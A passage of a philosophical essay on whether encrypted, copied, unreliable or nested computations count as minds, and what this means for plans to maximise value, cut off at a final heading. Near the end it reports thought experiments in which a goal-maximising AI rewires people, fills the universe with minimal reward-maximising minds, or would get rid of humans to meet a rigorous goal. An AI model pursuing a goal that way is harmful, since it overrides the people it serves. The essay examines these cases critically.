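Johnson and Lerchner reject the second premise, so the argument does not work against them. Aaronson's condition would also exclude any digital emulation that somebody could copy exactly. He admits this looks immoral, since it implies that we may torture a program that eloquently pleads for its life. He answers that if nothing irreversible happens to the program, we could always restore it from a backup or even run the torture backwards. That would erase the program's memory of the torture, but anyone who thinks the program was in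 pain will not accept that it undoes the pain.

A functionalist who accepts Chalmers's definition of implementation will find it hard to reject the premise about encryption. Suppose each simulated neuron has its own place in the computer's memory. Decryption then maps the contents of each place to that neuron's state. If one neuron had been in a different state, the encrypted numbers that depend on it would have been different too. The machine therefore satisfies the definition, which doesn't require that anyone be able to find the mapping.

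One could also object that the key existed at some time, so someone who knew the whole history of the universe could look it up. Taylor replies that a mind's present experience shouldn't depend directly on the distant past. The computer's starting state could also have come from a random number generator, without anyone ever making a key, though this is extremely unlikely.

### Three ways out

If every premise holds, h is not feasible to compute. Taylor then asks about g, which starts from the whole of reality, and finds three possibilities.

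If mind exceeds reality, even someone who knew everything real and could use all of reality's computing power could not feasibly work out what the encrypted mind believes. The mind's experiences would seem real to it, but they would be more like the answer to a sum that nobody had done. Taylor finds this the least intuitive option.

**Reality computes more than physics does.** Our universe might run on something more powerful than any computer we could build inside it. Suppose creatures in Conway's Game of Life protected their messages with RSA, a common encryption method. They might have no feasible way to break it, but we could break it with a large enough quantum computer. Similarly, something outside our universe could compute things that we can't feasibly compute. Taylor thinks this option has the fewest conceptual problems, but she wonders why we find ourselves in a universe with only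 quantum computing.

**Reality might hold more information than physics.** Facts about minds might exist in their own right, alongside facts about particles. A description of only the particles would then leave out information that nobody could feasibly reconstruct. Taylor calls this option fun to imagine and takes loose inspiration from HashLife, a program that runs the Game of Life quickly by storing large patterns and reusing them.

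She thinks that one of the last two is probably true, and that strict physicalism is therefore false.

### Whether anyone should be surprised

In a comment on the post, J Bostock found the first option the most intuitive. He saw no reason why something that knew the physical state of his brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. Taylor answered that this option concerns an observer who knows all of reality, not just physics. Another commenter asked why polynomial time matters so much. Taylor replied that if somebody has mined a bitcoin, we assume the computation happened somewhere, and that experiences too must come from some process.

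But the encrypted computer is such a process, and it runs in feasible time. Translating its states for an outsider is infeasible, but the mind doesn't need that translation to have its beliefs. A commenter made a similar point about rainbows. We can see a rainbow, though it may be infeasible to compute exactly how it looks from the state of every particle in the air, and nobody concludes that rainbows are beyond physics. Taylor doubted that the rainbow is that hard to compute, and said that if it is, it raises the same problem. That reply keeps her position consistent, but she still needs a reason to think that whatever a mind can observe must be easy to compute from reality. Without one, her premises support the claim that h is infeasible much better than they support rejecting physicalism.

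Bostock also suggested that the translation might be easier than it looks. Encryption is a reversible map from one set of states to another, so an observer who can build a causal model of an ordinary brain might be able to build the same model in the encrypted space. Taylor thought finding the right model would be infeasible, and another commenter explained why. It is easy to describe how a computer's parts affect one another, but to understand a brain, it helps to see its inputs and outputs and to notice when it returns to a similar state. Without the key, the inputs, outputs and states all look random.

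### Looking from the inside

Another reply was that an observer could encrypt a copy of itself under the same key and examine the mind from within. Many schemes use a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt, so the observer could do this without breaking the encryption. Taylor called this an interesting hypothetical. The commenter who suggested it later found that in some schemes an observer might not be able to recover the public key from the running computation, which would leave her three options open.

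Aaronson had already described a similar case in *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, crediting it to the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice wants to read some encrypted emails but has only the public key. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the upload, and lets the encrypted Alice read the emails. If encrypted minds are conscious, the encrypted Alice now knows what the emails say, but she can't feasibly get that knowledge out of the encryption. Running the computation in reverse would bring her back but erase what she had read.

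This method would therefore not help us decide whether an encrypted mind deserves our concern, since whoever found out could not tell us. But it might still let us help the mind. A programmer who knew how the encrypted data were laid out could apply a procedure that relieves the mind if it is in pain and otherwise leaves it alone, without learning whether it had been in pain.

Kosoy commented under Aaronson's post that Alice would have no experiences inside the encryption unless she knew the key or could find it by brute force. Her informal sketch relies on *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, in which the universe runs a program only if the universe's physical history would have differed had the program's output been different. Without the key, Alice can't predict how the encrypted states depend on what her simulated self does, so those states are more or less random in her model of the world.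 This rule contradicts Taylor's claim that the key makes no difference, because it makes a mind's existence depend on what somebody knows. Two people could therefore examine the same machine, one with the key and one without, and reach different conclusions about whether it contains a mind.

### One encrypted number, two minds

Wegloop and Vach use homomorphic encryption to argue for the opposite conclusion, that no computer can simulate a particular person's experience. In their toy scheme, one encrypted number can have two meanings, depending on the key.

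| Encrypted number | Read with key 3 | Read with key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

When the computer multiplies 10 by 16 and gets 160, it has worked out "1 AND 1 = 1" under key 3 and "0 AND 1 = 0" under key 5. Wegloop and Vach prove that any two different primes can serve as keys, so we can encrypt any two files of the same length as a single list of numbers.

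Suppose a program responds to videos exactly as a certain person would. We encrypt two videos as a single list, one of somebody asking "What is your name?" and one of a cat playing with yarn, and run the program on the list once. Decrypting the output with one key gives the person's answer to the question, and decrypting it with the other gives their reaction to the cat. If the same behaviour always comes with the same experience, this single run produced both the experience of hearing the question and the different experience of watching the cat. Wegloop and Vach regard this as a contradiction and give up the assumption that behaviour is enough to determine experience.

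This is a contradiction only if one run can have just one experience. Chalmers would say that the machine has two minds. Wegloop and Vach object that a shaken box of sand would then have countless experiences, because we could pick out grains whose positions spell the input file and wait until they happen to spell the output. But this mapping, like Putnam's for the rock, matches only one input with one output, and it would fail for a different video. The encrypted program would have responded correctly to any video, under either key. A functionalist can therefore accept that the machine has two minds without attributing experiences to the sand.

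The example still matters because it provides one machine that satisfies a strict definition for two minds with very different experiences, which Shagrir's gates did not. One mind could be dozing while the other was in agony. But the example is much less troubling than the popcorn, because the machine's memory limits the number of minds, and a describer cannot add more. Each encrypted number has to distinguish four cases, so it stores two bits, one for each mind. A third mind would need a third bit.

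### Keys, tables and simplicity

One commenter asked Taylor whether any string of bits would encode every possible mind, since some key would always decrypt it that way. This is true if the key can be as long as we like. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a mailing-list post, describes a cipher that adds a secret number between 0 and 999 to the message and keeps the last three digits. Without the key, an encrypted 512 could stand for any number in that range. If we used a new secret number for every step of a simulation, we could decrypt any string into any mind, and the list of secret numbers would be equivalent to Johnson's popcorn table.

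Taylor referred this commenter to the end of her post, where she mentions replies to the triviality argument. When another commenter asked about decrypting one computation in two ways, she suggested that almost all *short* keys would produce noise. There are too few short keys for a second meaningful reading to turn up by chance. The popcorn table also grows with every step of the cat's program, whereas a key of fixed length can decrypt a simulation that runs for years. So an encrypted mind really does differ from a bag of popcorn, and a good rule should reflect that difference.

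Tomasik's simplicity weights don't handle encrypted minds very well. Including a 10,000-bit key in an interpretation reduces its weight by a factor of about 10^3,010. We could avoid this with a short program that tries every key until one fits, since Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. But ignoring running time also allowed a rock to serve as the clock for a simulation of the whole universe. If we instead add one bit of complexity for each doubling of the running time, a search of 2^128 steps reduces the encrypted mind's weight by a factor of about 3 × 10^38. Either way, the mind's pain would count for almost nothing, as would the pain of the torturer's encrypted victim.

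A rule that ignored how hard a key is to find could count the encrypted mind fully, be short and give one correct answer. It would then be clean in two of the three senses but not the third, because someone who found such a machine without the key could not tell whether it was simulating a sleepy cat, a disaster or a company's payroll.

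## What inexact judgements cost

Someone who finds an encrypted computer without its key can still believe there is a right answer about what it is running. Taylor was prepared to accept the bolder position that for some systems there is no fully objective answer, and that people have to judge them anyway. Johnson thinks this defeats the aim of reducing suffering. His 2017 essay criticised the Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group that Tomasik had co-founded with that aim.

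### Disagreements about who suffers

Johnson argues that two people who agree that no definition of suffering is the correct one have no way to settle whether a given creature suffers. They can only set one intuition against another, as he thinks Tomasik and Yudkowsky do when they disagree about animals. If functionalists can't settle whether dogs suffer, he sees no chance that they will settle harder cases, such as an emulated brain that can't tell anyone how it feels. In 2017 he thought the disagreement did little harm, partly because nobody was known to have built such a being.

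A fact of the matter would not end these disputes by itself. Tononi believes there is a fact about whether Aaronson's grid of logic gates is conscious, and he and Aaronson still disagree. People who deny that there is such a fact can appeal to evidence as well as intuitions. Yudkowsky excludes dogs because he thinks they lack higher-order reasoning, and an experiment could show that he is wrong about that.

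They can also find out why they disagree. Open Philanthropy (2016) published notes of a conversation between Tomasik and Luke Muehlhauser, who was investigating which beings are conscious. Tomasik said that abilities such as learning from rewards each add to a system's degree of consciousness, but that everything fits the concept at least slightly. Muehlhauser suggested that their core disagreement stemmed from this principle. Identifying the source didn't resolve the disagreement, but two people who know why they disagree no longer need to argue about every species separately.

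Tomasik also hopes that opinions will converge. When Johnson asked him what makes one definition of consciousness better than another, he pointed to agreement among our feelings of empathy, principles against discrimination, and the findings of cognitive science about minds. Johnson answers that opinions can converge on the truth only if there is a truth to make them converge.

But opinions sometimes converge for other reasons. In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that left out Pluto. They had the same data about the outer solar system and wanted a shared category, but nobody had discovered that the old usage was false. People with similar feelings who read the same neuroscience might settle on a definition of suffering similarly, and they could not then claim to have got it right. If everyone accepted a definition that left out crabs, nobody would have made a mistake about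 crabs. Anyone who thinks pain is bad because of how it feels will find that very hard to believe.

Johnson also doubts that people can care about something they can't define. He imagines people campaigning against "gnireffus" (suffering spelled backwards), which they call the most terrible thing in the cosmos while saying that what counts as gnireffus is rather subjective. Max Daniel, then the institute's executive director, replied that the concept of a table is just as vague, yet people have no trouble talking about tables. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Johnson answers that if "suffering" gets its meaning from its place in our language, it will lose that meaning as we move away from the situations in which we learned to use it. The institute wanted to apply the word to simulated brains and even characters in video games.

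I think Johnson is right about the distant cases and wrong about the near ones. People care a great deal about friendship without being able to define it. An inexact concept causes trouble when the signs we normally apply it by no longer occur together. Until the 1980s, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. Then women began to give birth to children conceived from other women's eggs, and courts had to decide which woman to call the mother. They could ask what the law needed the word for, such as deciding who must look after the child. A video game character may cry out and avoid injury without having anything like a nervous system. Asking what we need the word "suffering" for doesn't help much here, because we need it to pick out the states we ought to prevent, and we don't know whether the character is in one.

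His last objection concerns what people might do with such a concept. He thinks any two of the following beliefs are safe to hold together, but that all three could justify anything:

- suffering is what is bad;
- it is critically important to eliminate what is bad from the universe;
- each of us must define suffering for ourselves.

Johnson adds that the institute had always been thoughtful and cooperative, and that he worries about what the ideas permit. However, most of the danger seems to come from the second belief. Someone who was certain that Φ measures consciousness, and equally determined to eliminate what is bad, could sacrifice a city for a grid of logic gates and cite an objective definition to justify it. The third belief does remove one safeguard, because critics can't show that a fanatic's definition is false. They can still object that he applies it inconsistently, or that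 his duty to reduce suffering doesn't override other people's rights.

Taylor herself had conceded several such drawbacks. Without a simple ethical theory, it is harder to criticise other people for acting badly, and harder for groups to coordinate. People have to keep conflicting views in mind, and they can't always justify their actions in words. Ethics had these problems long before anyone asked what physical systems compute. Hospital ethics committees, for example, have to reach decisions and usually do, even though their members hold different theories.

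### Counting copies

Two people who agree that a program suffers may still disagree about how many sufferers there are. Aaronson imagines a computer that simulates your brain and, purely to guard against errors, runs the code three times and takes a majority vote. He asks whether this would produce three copies of your consciousness, and whether it would matter if the copies were on different planets or in different centuries. Your brain contains a lot of redundancy too, so the same reasoning might give you several minds already.

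The philosopher Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, which feel alike but are separate. He calls this thesis *Duplication*. On the opposite thesis, *Unification*, there is a single experience that happens to have two brains behind it. If Unification were true, someone who copied a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. (Kosoy and Appel's theory has a similar result, since a second run of the same program adds nothing.)

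Bostrom points out that the universe is quite likely infinite. If so, every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do, and under Unification we could never cause or prevent any experience. Unification also implies that your brain might begin to produce experiences at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

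Unification would also undermine ordinary evidence. Astronomers measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will misread their instruments and get 3.1 degrees. We trust our own reading because such mistakes are rare. But under Unification each distinct experience exists only once, so the mistaken readings would be no rarer than the correct ones.

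These arguments show that living by Unification would be disastrous, which isn't quite the same as showing that it is false. Bostrom may not need to show that it is false, because he thinks the question gets part of its content from what the answer implies for ethics and evidence. Without such implications, he thinks, a physicalist could dismiss it as a dispute about words.

Duplication also raises the question of when one mind becomes two. Bostrom imagines a conscious program running on a computer made of copper wires. We draw an imaginary plane along the length of every wire, dividing it into two halves. We then slide a thin sheet of insulation into the plane and pull the halves apart into two computers. Drawing the plane changes nothing, and pulling the halves apart only moves two systems that already work independently. The second mind must therefore appear when we insert the insulation.

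No current was crossing the plane, so the insulation doesn't change anything that happens in the wires. It only removes the possibility that, if something blocked one half of a wire, the current could flow around through the other half. Bostrom concludes that such possibilities help determine how many minds there are. Anyone who agrees with Maudlin that idle connections make no difference to experience will find this hard to accept.

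Bostrom says that an extra experience appears once a separate stretch of processing is extensive enough to have been conscious by itself. His answer to Aaronson's question therefore depends on how often the computer votes. If three circuits combine their results after every elementary operation, no circuit does enough on its own to support an experience, so there is one mind. If each completes a whole day of simulated life before the vote, there are three. The rule is clear, but nobody knows how long that stretch must be, and the answer may well be vague.

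The number of minds we count can reverse a decision. Suppose we can spare either the simulated person 10 units of pain or an ordinary person 20. If the three runs amount to one mind, we should spare the ordinary person. If they amount to two, the pains are equal, and if they amount to three, the computer contains 30 units of pain and we should spare the simulated person.

### Fractions of a mind

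The number of minds need not be whole. Bostrom considers a computer whose logic gates each have a 99 per cent chance of giving the right output. On one lucky run every gate responds correctly, and the computer passes through the same states as a reliable machine running a conscious program. He would say that the computer had run the program if its gates were almost perfect, but that it had only resembled the program by accident if they were completely random. He finds it implausible that experience disappears suddenly at some exact degree of unreliability, so he suggests that its quantity falls gradually, which means a machine might contain 0.85 of a mind.

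A person with 0.85 of a mind would not feel any different. Bostrom says there would be less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a certain pain than when two people have it. This possibility also weakens Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips, which relies on it being odd for someone not to notice a change in their own experience. If only the quantity of experience fell, red would look the same and the person would have no change to notice. Bostrom concludes only that Chalmers has not ruled out chips reducing the quantity.

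One could say instead that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable machine runs the program. Bostrom replies that we could then treat fractions as a refinement of our concept of a mind, which would let us give a definite answer where the old concept doesn't. But he specifies only that the quantity varies smoothly with reliability, and there are many ways to turn reliability into a number. If we use the reliability of a single gate, the lucky machine might count as 0.99 of a mind. If we instead use the chance that a whole run of a million operations would succeed, we get 0.99^1,000,000, or about 10^−4,365. The machine's pain would matter almost fully on the first scale and negligibly on the second, and we can't determine which scale to use from facts about the machine.

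A quantum computer often runs a calculation forwards and then backwards to erase its working. Aaronson asks whether a brain simulated this way would have its thoughts a second time on the way back, or no thoughts at all because the whole procedure leaves everything as it was. He also describes putting a yes-or-no question to a simulated brain by repeatedly activating it only very slightly. With 100 attempts, each with a 1 in 10,000 probability of activating the brain, we can learn that the answer is yes, though the total probability that the simulation ran is only 1 per cent. He asks whether the brain was conscious in just that 1 per cent.

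Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that companies run large language models, the programs behind chatbots, on clusters of graphics processors that often interweave the calculations for many replies. If the calculation behind one reply would be conscious when run alone, it is unclear what to say when it is interwoven with others. Shiller looks for help in the philosophical literature on personal identity.

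Bostrom's test suggests counting the calculations separately if each would have continued unchanged had the others been different. Chalmers's requirement that each component have its own region of the hardware might give a different count. With a thousand replies in progress, the choice between such tests could matter more than any decision about how much suffering one reply involves.

### Minds inside minds

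In *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, Tomasik (2015) considers minds that contain other minds, unlike copies, which are separate from one another. His clearest case is the China brain, a thought experiment in which the people of China telephone one another to reproduce the pattern of signals between neurons. A functionalist who accepts that this creates a collective mind must also accept that the citizens remain conscious while they make their calls.

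We could count both the citizens and the collective. But if one citizen's calls hardly matter to the pattern, the population without him would also carry it out, and it is unclear whether that makes another mind. Suppose that 1,000 people each enjoy a day of making calls, worth +1, and that the mind they form together is in distress, worth −600.

| What we count | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
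| Only the people | 1,000 × 1 | +1,000 |
| Only the collective mind | −600 | −600 |
| Both | 1,000 − 600 | +400 |
| Both, and every group that leaves out one person | 1,000 − 600 − 1,000 × 600 | −599,600 |

Whether the day was worth having depends on the row we choose. Tomasik rejects the first two, because the collective has experiences that none of its members has, and the members don't lose consciousness by taking part. "Only the smallest" would exclude people, since he attributes some trace of consciousness to neurons and atoms. "Only the largest" would count only the whole universe, as a single mind.

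Counting every possible system is no better. A set of N atoms has 2^N subsets, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Most subsets are absurd, such as half of your brain together with half of a stranger's. If we count only connected ones, we still get your body, your body with a little air in front of the forehead, and a vast number of other variations. A large person would contain far more of these overlapping systems than a small one, so the same toothache would be far worse in the large person.

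Tomasik finds one proposal somewhat promising. For each kind of experience, we would describe the pattern of processing it involves, search the universe for that pattern, and count only the smallest systems that contain it. We wouldn't count your body with the extra air, because a smaller system contains the same pattern. But there may be an astronomical number of kinds of experience, and searching for only a few might leave out much that matters.

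Another approach is to count pains instead of the systems that have them. If your body, and your body without one of its cells, share a single toothache, we count the toothache once. This works well when the systems overlap almost completely, but less well for two people whose brains share only the sensations of one hand. When a hammer hits the hand, counting the pain once seems unfair, because two people are suffering. We could say that the sensation is shared but each person has their own distress about it, and count the distress twice. We would then have to decide how much of a pain's badness lies in the sensation.

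For now, Tomasik uses what he calls a hacky procedure. He picks out the levels of organisation that seem most distinct and the most unified individuals at each level, weights those individuals by how sentient they appear, and adds them up. He hopes this approximates the better method he would accept after more thought, and he would leave the rest to future generations. But he worries that they might adopt a theory so abstract that they lose sight of how terrible ordinary animal suffering is.

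Very little of this is specific to computation. Bostrom argues for Duplication using two physically identical brains before he mentions computers. Physical theories of consciousness also have to draw boundaries between minds. Tomasik shows that even somebody who only wanted to maximise paperclips would face similar questions, since a paperclip without its tips could still hold paper and might count as a second paperclip. Computation makes counting harder mainly because copying, voting and interweaving are easy for a machine, whereas nobody can run a brain three times.

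### Choosing when there is no fact

On Bostrom's alternative reading, the number of minds a machine contains is indeterminate, which is different from being unknown. A coin under a cup shows either heads or tails, and we can lift the cup to find out which. But if a builder has put up three walls and half a roof, we can know everything about the structure and still have no answer to whether it is a house.

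Research into a machine's state can be worth more if the state is unknown than if there is no fact about it. Suppose a machine is either content, worth +10, or in pain, worth −100, and we consider the two equally likely. Leaving it on has an expected value of (10 − 100) / 2 = −45, so we should switch it off, which is worth 0. A perfect test would let us leave it on only if it is content, which raises the expected value to 10 / 2 = 5, so the test is worth 5. If there is no fact about which state the machine is in, no test can gain us anything.

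Philosophers who write about vagueness often use a cautious rule for cases without a fact. Let V_i(X) be the value of option X under interpretation i. Then X is determinately better than Y only if

V_i(X) > V_i(Y) for every acceptable interpretation i.

| Option | Value if we interpret the machine as content | Value if we interpret it as in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it running | +10 | −100 |
| Switch it off | 0 | 0 |
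| Leave it running and pay a pointless fee | +9 | −101 |

Leaving the machine running is determinately better than leaving it running and paying the fee. But the rule doesn't rank either option against switching the machine off, because the two interpretations disagree.

The rule ranks fewer options as the number of interpretations grows. If n interpretations ranked two options independently and at random, they would all agree with probability 2^(1−n), which is one half for two interpretations and 1 in 512 for ten. Real interpretations of a nervous system surely agree much more often than that. Still, doubt about a single machine can affect other decisions. Suppose a doctor can relieve a child's pain, a gain of 50 under every interpretation, but only by running a computer whose experience is worth +100 or −100, depending on the interpretation. The treatment is then worth +150 or −50, and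 the rule no longer ranks it above doing nothing.

If we accepted every interpretation, including the popcorn tables, the rule would rank nothing, because for any comparison, some table would reverse it. A computationalist would escape Johnson's charge of contradiction this way, but she would have no guidance. She therefore needs to limit which interpretations are acceptable, and a strict definition of implementation like Chalmers's could provide that limit.

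She also needs some way to act when the rule doesn't rank her options. If she allows herself any option that isn't determinately worse than another, she could switch the machine off and later pay the fee to turn it back on, since neither step is determinately worse than doing nothing. She would end up with the third option when she could have kept the first, which is better on every interpretation of the machine.

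A more cautious person could compare the worst cases and switch the machine off, since 0 is better than −100. This method always gives an answer, but the answer depends entirely on the most alarming acceptable interpretation. We could instead average over the interpretations, as Tomasik does. That treats indeterminacy like uncertainty, with weights in place of probabilities, but we have already seen two ordinary-looking reference machines give opposite rankings.

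The philosopher Robert Williams defends another approach to decisions under indeterminacy. Roughly, an agent may resolve the indeterminacy arbitrarily, but that choice constrains her later ones. Someone who switched the machine off because she interpreted it as being in pain would have a reason not to pay to turn it back on. An obvious danger in ethics is that the owner of a profitable machine could pick the interpretation on which it is content and keep to it. He could toss a coin instead, but a choice he has to keep to is very close to a convention, and other owners might adopt different conventions.

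Legislators have long dealt with vague concepts by convention. Nothing about a person's eighteenth birthday makes them an adult, but legislators have to set an age, and choosing 18 does little harm because people of 17 and 19 are so alike. With a computation, however, one interpretation may describe contentment and a rival interpretation agony, so a convention that picks the wrong one, if there is a wrong one, could be catastrophic.

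That problem does seem specific to computation, but it arises only if the interpretations conflict. The encrypted machine with two keys contains two minds, so we can add up their experiences without choosing between interpretations. For the interpretations to conflict, a system would have to satisfy a strict definition for two very different minds while containing only one of them. Nobody has shown that any animal's brain is like that, and under every reasonable interpretation of a dog's nervous system, a burn is presumably worse for the dog than no burn.

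## What it means for plans to fill the universe with value

A vet can treat a dog's burn without a theory of which physical systems implement which computations, but people deciding what to do with a galaxy are choosing which physical systems will exist. If they want as much value as possible, they will look for the arrangement of matter that yields the most value per unit of energy. Johnson thought the missing mapping would do the most damage to such plans, and considering what these people would build may show why.

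### Hedonium

Hedonium is the extreme case. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* defines it as the arrangement of the universe's resources best for producing pleasurable experience. Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay, along with *dolorium*, its counterpart for pain.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how an AI whose only final goal was pleasure might make hedonium (the quotations page *Hedonium* reproduces the passage). The AI might first turn matter into *computronium*, the arrangement best suited to computing, and use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. To save resources, it would leave out any mental faculty that pleasure doesn't require and take every shortcut its definition of pleasure allowed. It might simulate only reward circuitry.

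What the AI builds therefore depends on its definition of pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a "Golem Genie" that enforces a moral theory you give it literally, throughout the universe, for ever. You could tell it to maximise pleasure, defined as some neuroscientists define it, as a "gloss" that certain regions of the human brain add to sensations. The genie might then rewire people to feel the greatest possible gloss while they lie motionless on the ground. If you define pleasure as any reward signal, it might make trillions of tiny minds, each raising its signal to the highest number it can.

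Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that pleasure isn't the only thing we value. Their second example also raises the problem of interpretation, because someone has to decide which physical state represents the highest number. For example, 11111111 is 255 in ordinary binary but −1 under the usual convention for negative numbers, so a genie that filled the universe with 1s might be giving every mind in it a slightly negative reward.

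With Tomasik's machine that learns from rewards, we could choose between the two conventions by watching what the machine did next. A mind that only holds its signal at the maximum gives us no later behavior to watch. We could still ask how it would have responded to a different signal, but the genie leaves out everything its definition doesn't require. If the definition doesn't include learning, the genie will have removed the parts that would respond, and with them the evidence that could have shown the definition was wrong.

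### Tegmark's particles

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark considers proposals to give a superintelligent AI a final goal that protects human values. He thinks any goal for the whole universe is hard to define. "Win the chess game" is a clear goal because the context is limited, but a goal for the entire future has no such limits. Quantum effects aside, he argues, a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. It isn't clear from physics that time has an end, and if the AI produced the right arrangement earlier, it would typically not last.

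Max Tegmark worries that an AI may discover that its goal is undefined. Suppose we tell it to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It encourages compassion and church attendance until it understands human beings completely and finds that there are no souls. If Johnson is right, an AI told to maximise happy computations might likewise learn that nothing in physics determines which computations are happy.

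Tegmark thinks the only goals we can now program that are sure to remain well defined are goals stated in physical quantities. He lists several that an AI could maximise:

- the fraction of matter that is in the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli*;
- "causal entropy", a stand-in for the range of future opportunities;
- the AI's ability to predict the future;
- the universe's capacity for computation;
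- the amount of consciousness, as Tononi's theory measures it.

He has no reason to believe any of these is desirable. Maximising consciousness, for instance, could favour 10 billion people in unbearable suffering over 9 billion happy ones. He also thinks humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI with a rigorous goal could probably achieve it better by getting rid of us.

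Johnson quoted Tegmark's abstract in his 2016 post to show that we need precise moral terms. Tegmark shares Johnson's view that a goal must "compile" to physics. But meeting that requirement does little by itself to make a goal worth pursuing. Entropy, which is on Tegmark's list, compiles perfectly, and nobody wants to maximise it.

Tegmark's requirement also leaves room for goals that ignore most physical details, because a goal for the universe needs only a rule that gives each arrangement a value. Every arrangement of a gas, for example, either meets the goal "keep this gas below 300 kelvin" or doesn't, although the goal doesn't mention any particular molecule. A clean mapping from physics to computations, together with Tomasik's V, would be such a rule. So Tegmark's argument doesn't exclude computational goals, but a well-defined one needs the mapping. Some of his own candidates also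 need further definition. To maximise the matter in human form, an AI must know what counts as a human, and that can be carved up in different ways, as Tomasik's C-fibres can.

### Why optimising is harder than judging

Rules that agree about every mind we know can still disagree completely about what to build. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives an example from moral philosophy. Some philosophers think wellbeing consists in good experiences, some think it consists in getting what you want, and others add goods such as knowledge and friendship. These theories mostly recommend the same things today, because money, education and health improve wellbeing according to all of them. But a civilisation that could design new beings might fill the future with "happiness machines", which live in bliss without autonomy or growth. That could be the best possible future according to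 the first theory, but it might lose almost everything of value according to the third.

Criteria for which physical systems have experiences can likewise agree on familiar cases but favor very different plans. A functionalist and a supporter of integrated information theory agree that a healthy human brain is conscious. To get the most experience from each unit of energy, however, the functionalist might run minimal programs on ordinary chips, which may have almost no Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness. The supporter of the theory might build enormous versions of Aaronson's grid of logic gates, which compute nothing the functionalist cares about.

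We can illustrate such a case with invented numbers. Criterion 1 favours arrangement X, and criterion 2 favours arrangement Y. Each pair below gives the score per unit of energy, first under criterion 1 and then under criterion 2.

| Use of the energy | Each criterion gives the other's favourite 0 | Each criterion counts the other's favourite as suffering |
|---|---|---|
| All X | (1000, 0) | (1000, −1000) |
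| All Y | (0, 1000) | (−1000, 1000) |
| Half X, half Y | (500, 500) | (0, 0) |
| Human-like minds | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |

Human-like minds score 10 on both criteria, so someone who judged only those minds would never notice that the criteria disagree. The disagreement appears only when people start looking for the highest score.

In the middle column, a compromise of half X and half Y is fifty times better than human-like minds on both criteria, and we can see this without deciding how points on one criterion compare with points on the other. In the right-hand column, the same compromise is worth nothing, so human-like minds are better. Changing the proportions doesn't help, because any extra X makes the total negative under criterion 2, and any extra Y makes it negative under criterion 1.

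The compromise fails only if the criteria are almost exactly opposed. If each criterion gives a score of −p to the option the other ranks highest, an even split scores (1000 − p)/2 on both, which is less than 10 only when p is above 980. Most rival criteria are probably not so opposed, since a functionalist has no reason to think the grid of gates is in agony. But two conventions that give a reward signal opposite signs would be exactly opposed.

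The compromise of dividing resources equally also works less well as the number of criteria grows. Suppose there are n criteria, and for each there is an option that scores 1000 by that criterion and 0 by the others. Dividing resources equally among these options yields a score of 1000/n by every criterion, so human-like minds, which score 10 by every criterion, do better once n is above 100. A planner who takes very many criteria seriously therefore has a reason to build minds that have value under all of them.

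These results depend on the gap between 1000 and 10. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the real gap to be large, because they think the value people can get from a unit of resources varies enormously, as wealth and city sizes do. They quote Bertrand Russell's claim that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built, and they admit that Russell was probably exaggerating. They also argue more generally that there are astronomically many ways to use matter, so the best is likely to be far better than a typical one. The best use might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

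A planner might try to avoid choosing a criterion by training a program on familiar cases. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes a "sentience classifier" that learns from human reports how good or bad various brain states are. He suggests that we might have to take it on faith that the classifier still applies to very simple or alien minds. That may be tolerable for judging how a rabbit feels, but it is much riskier when we search every possible arrangement of matter for the highest score, because the search will favour systems that the classifier wrongly scores too high.

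Tomasik gives an example of how strange the winners could be. Suppose we define reinforcement as a system doing something and then continuing to do it to a greater degree. A falling ball fits this definition, since it keeps falling and falls faster. A person judging the ball would notice that the definition was wrong, but the Golem Genie would follow it and start dropping balls.

### When simple processes dominate

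Tomasik's simplicity weights favour trivial computations, which occur everywhere in physics, whereas computations as complex as a human being are extremely rare. He thinks that if the trivial computations dominate the total, this would strengthen other arguments that suffering in fundamental physics may matter more than all other suffering.

Sheer numbers could have this effect even without the weights. Suppose each of the universe's roughly 10^80 atoms mattered 10^−60 times as much as a person. Together they would matter as much as 10^20 people, about ten billion times Earth's present population.

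We could ignore the atoms' welfare when comparing plans only if no plan affected it. Filling the universe with anything means moving, heating and cooling matter, which could affect it. If a plan changed the atoms' total welfare by one part in a billion, the change would matter as much as 10^11 people, more than are alive today. We would also have to know whether the change was good or bad, which is no easier to tell for particles than for a cartoon character. Tomasik, who makes this comparison, asks whether the character suffers when somebody beats him up or is built to enjoy injury. He thinks such questions are close to fantasy because the moving pixels are so much simpler than human feelings.

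Someone who thinks only things with a complex causal structure count morally can give atoms a value of zero and avoid this result. Tomasik prefers a gradual scale to a cutoff, so he can't avoid it that way. A physicalist who thinks every electron has a little experience has the same difficulty, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the lack of a clean mapping from physical states to computations.

### How much one mistake could cost

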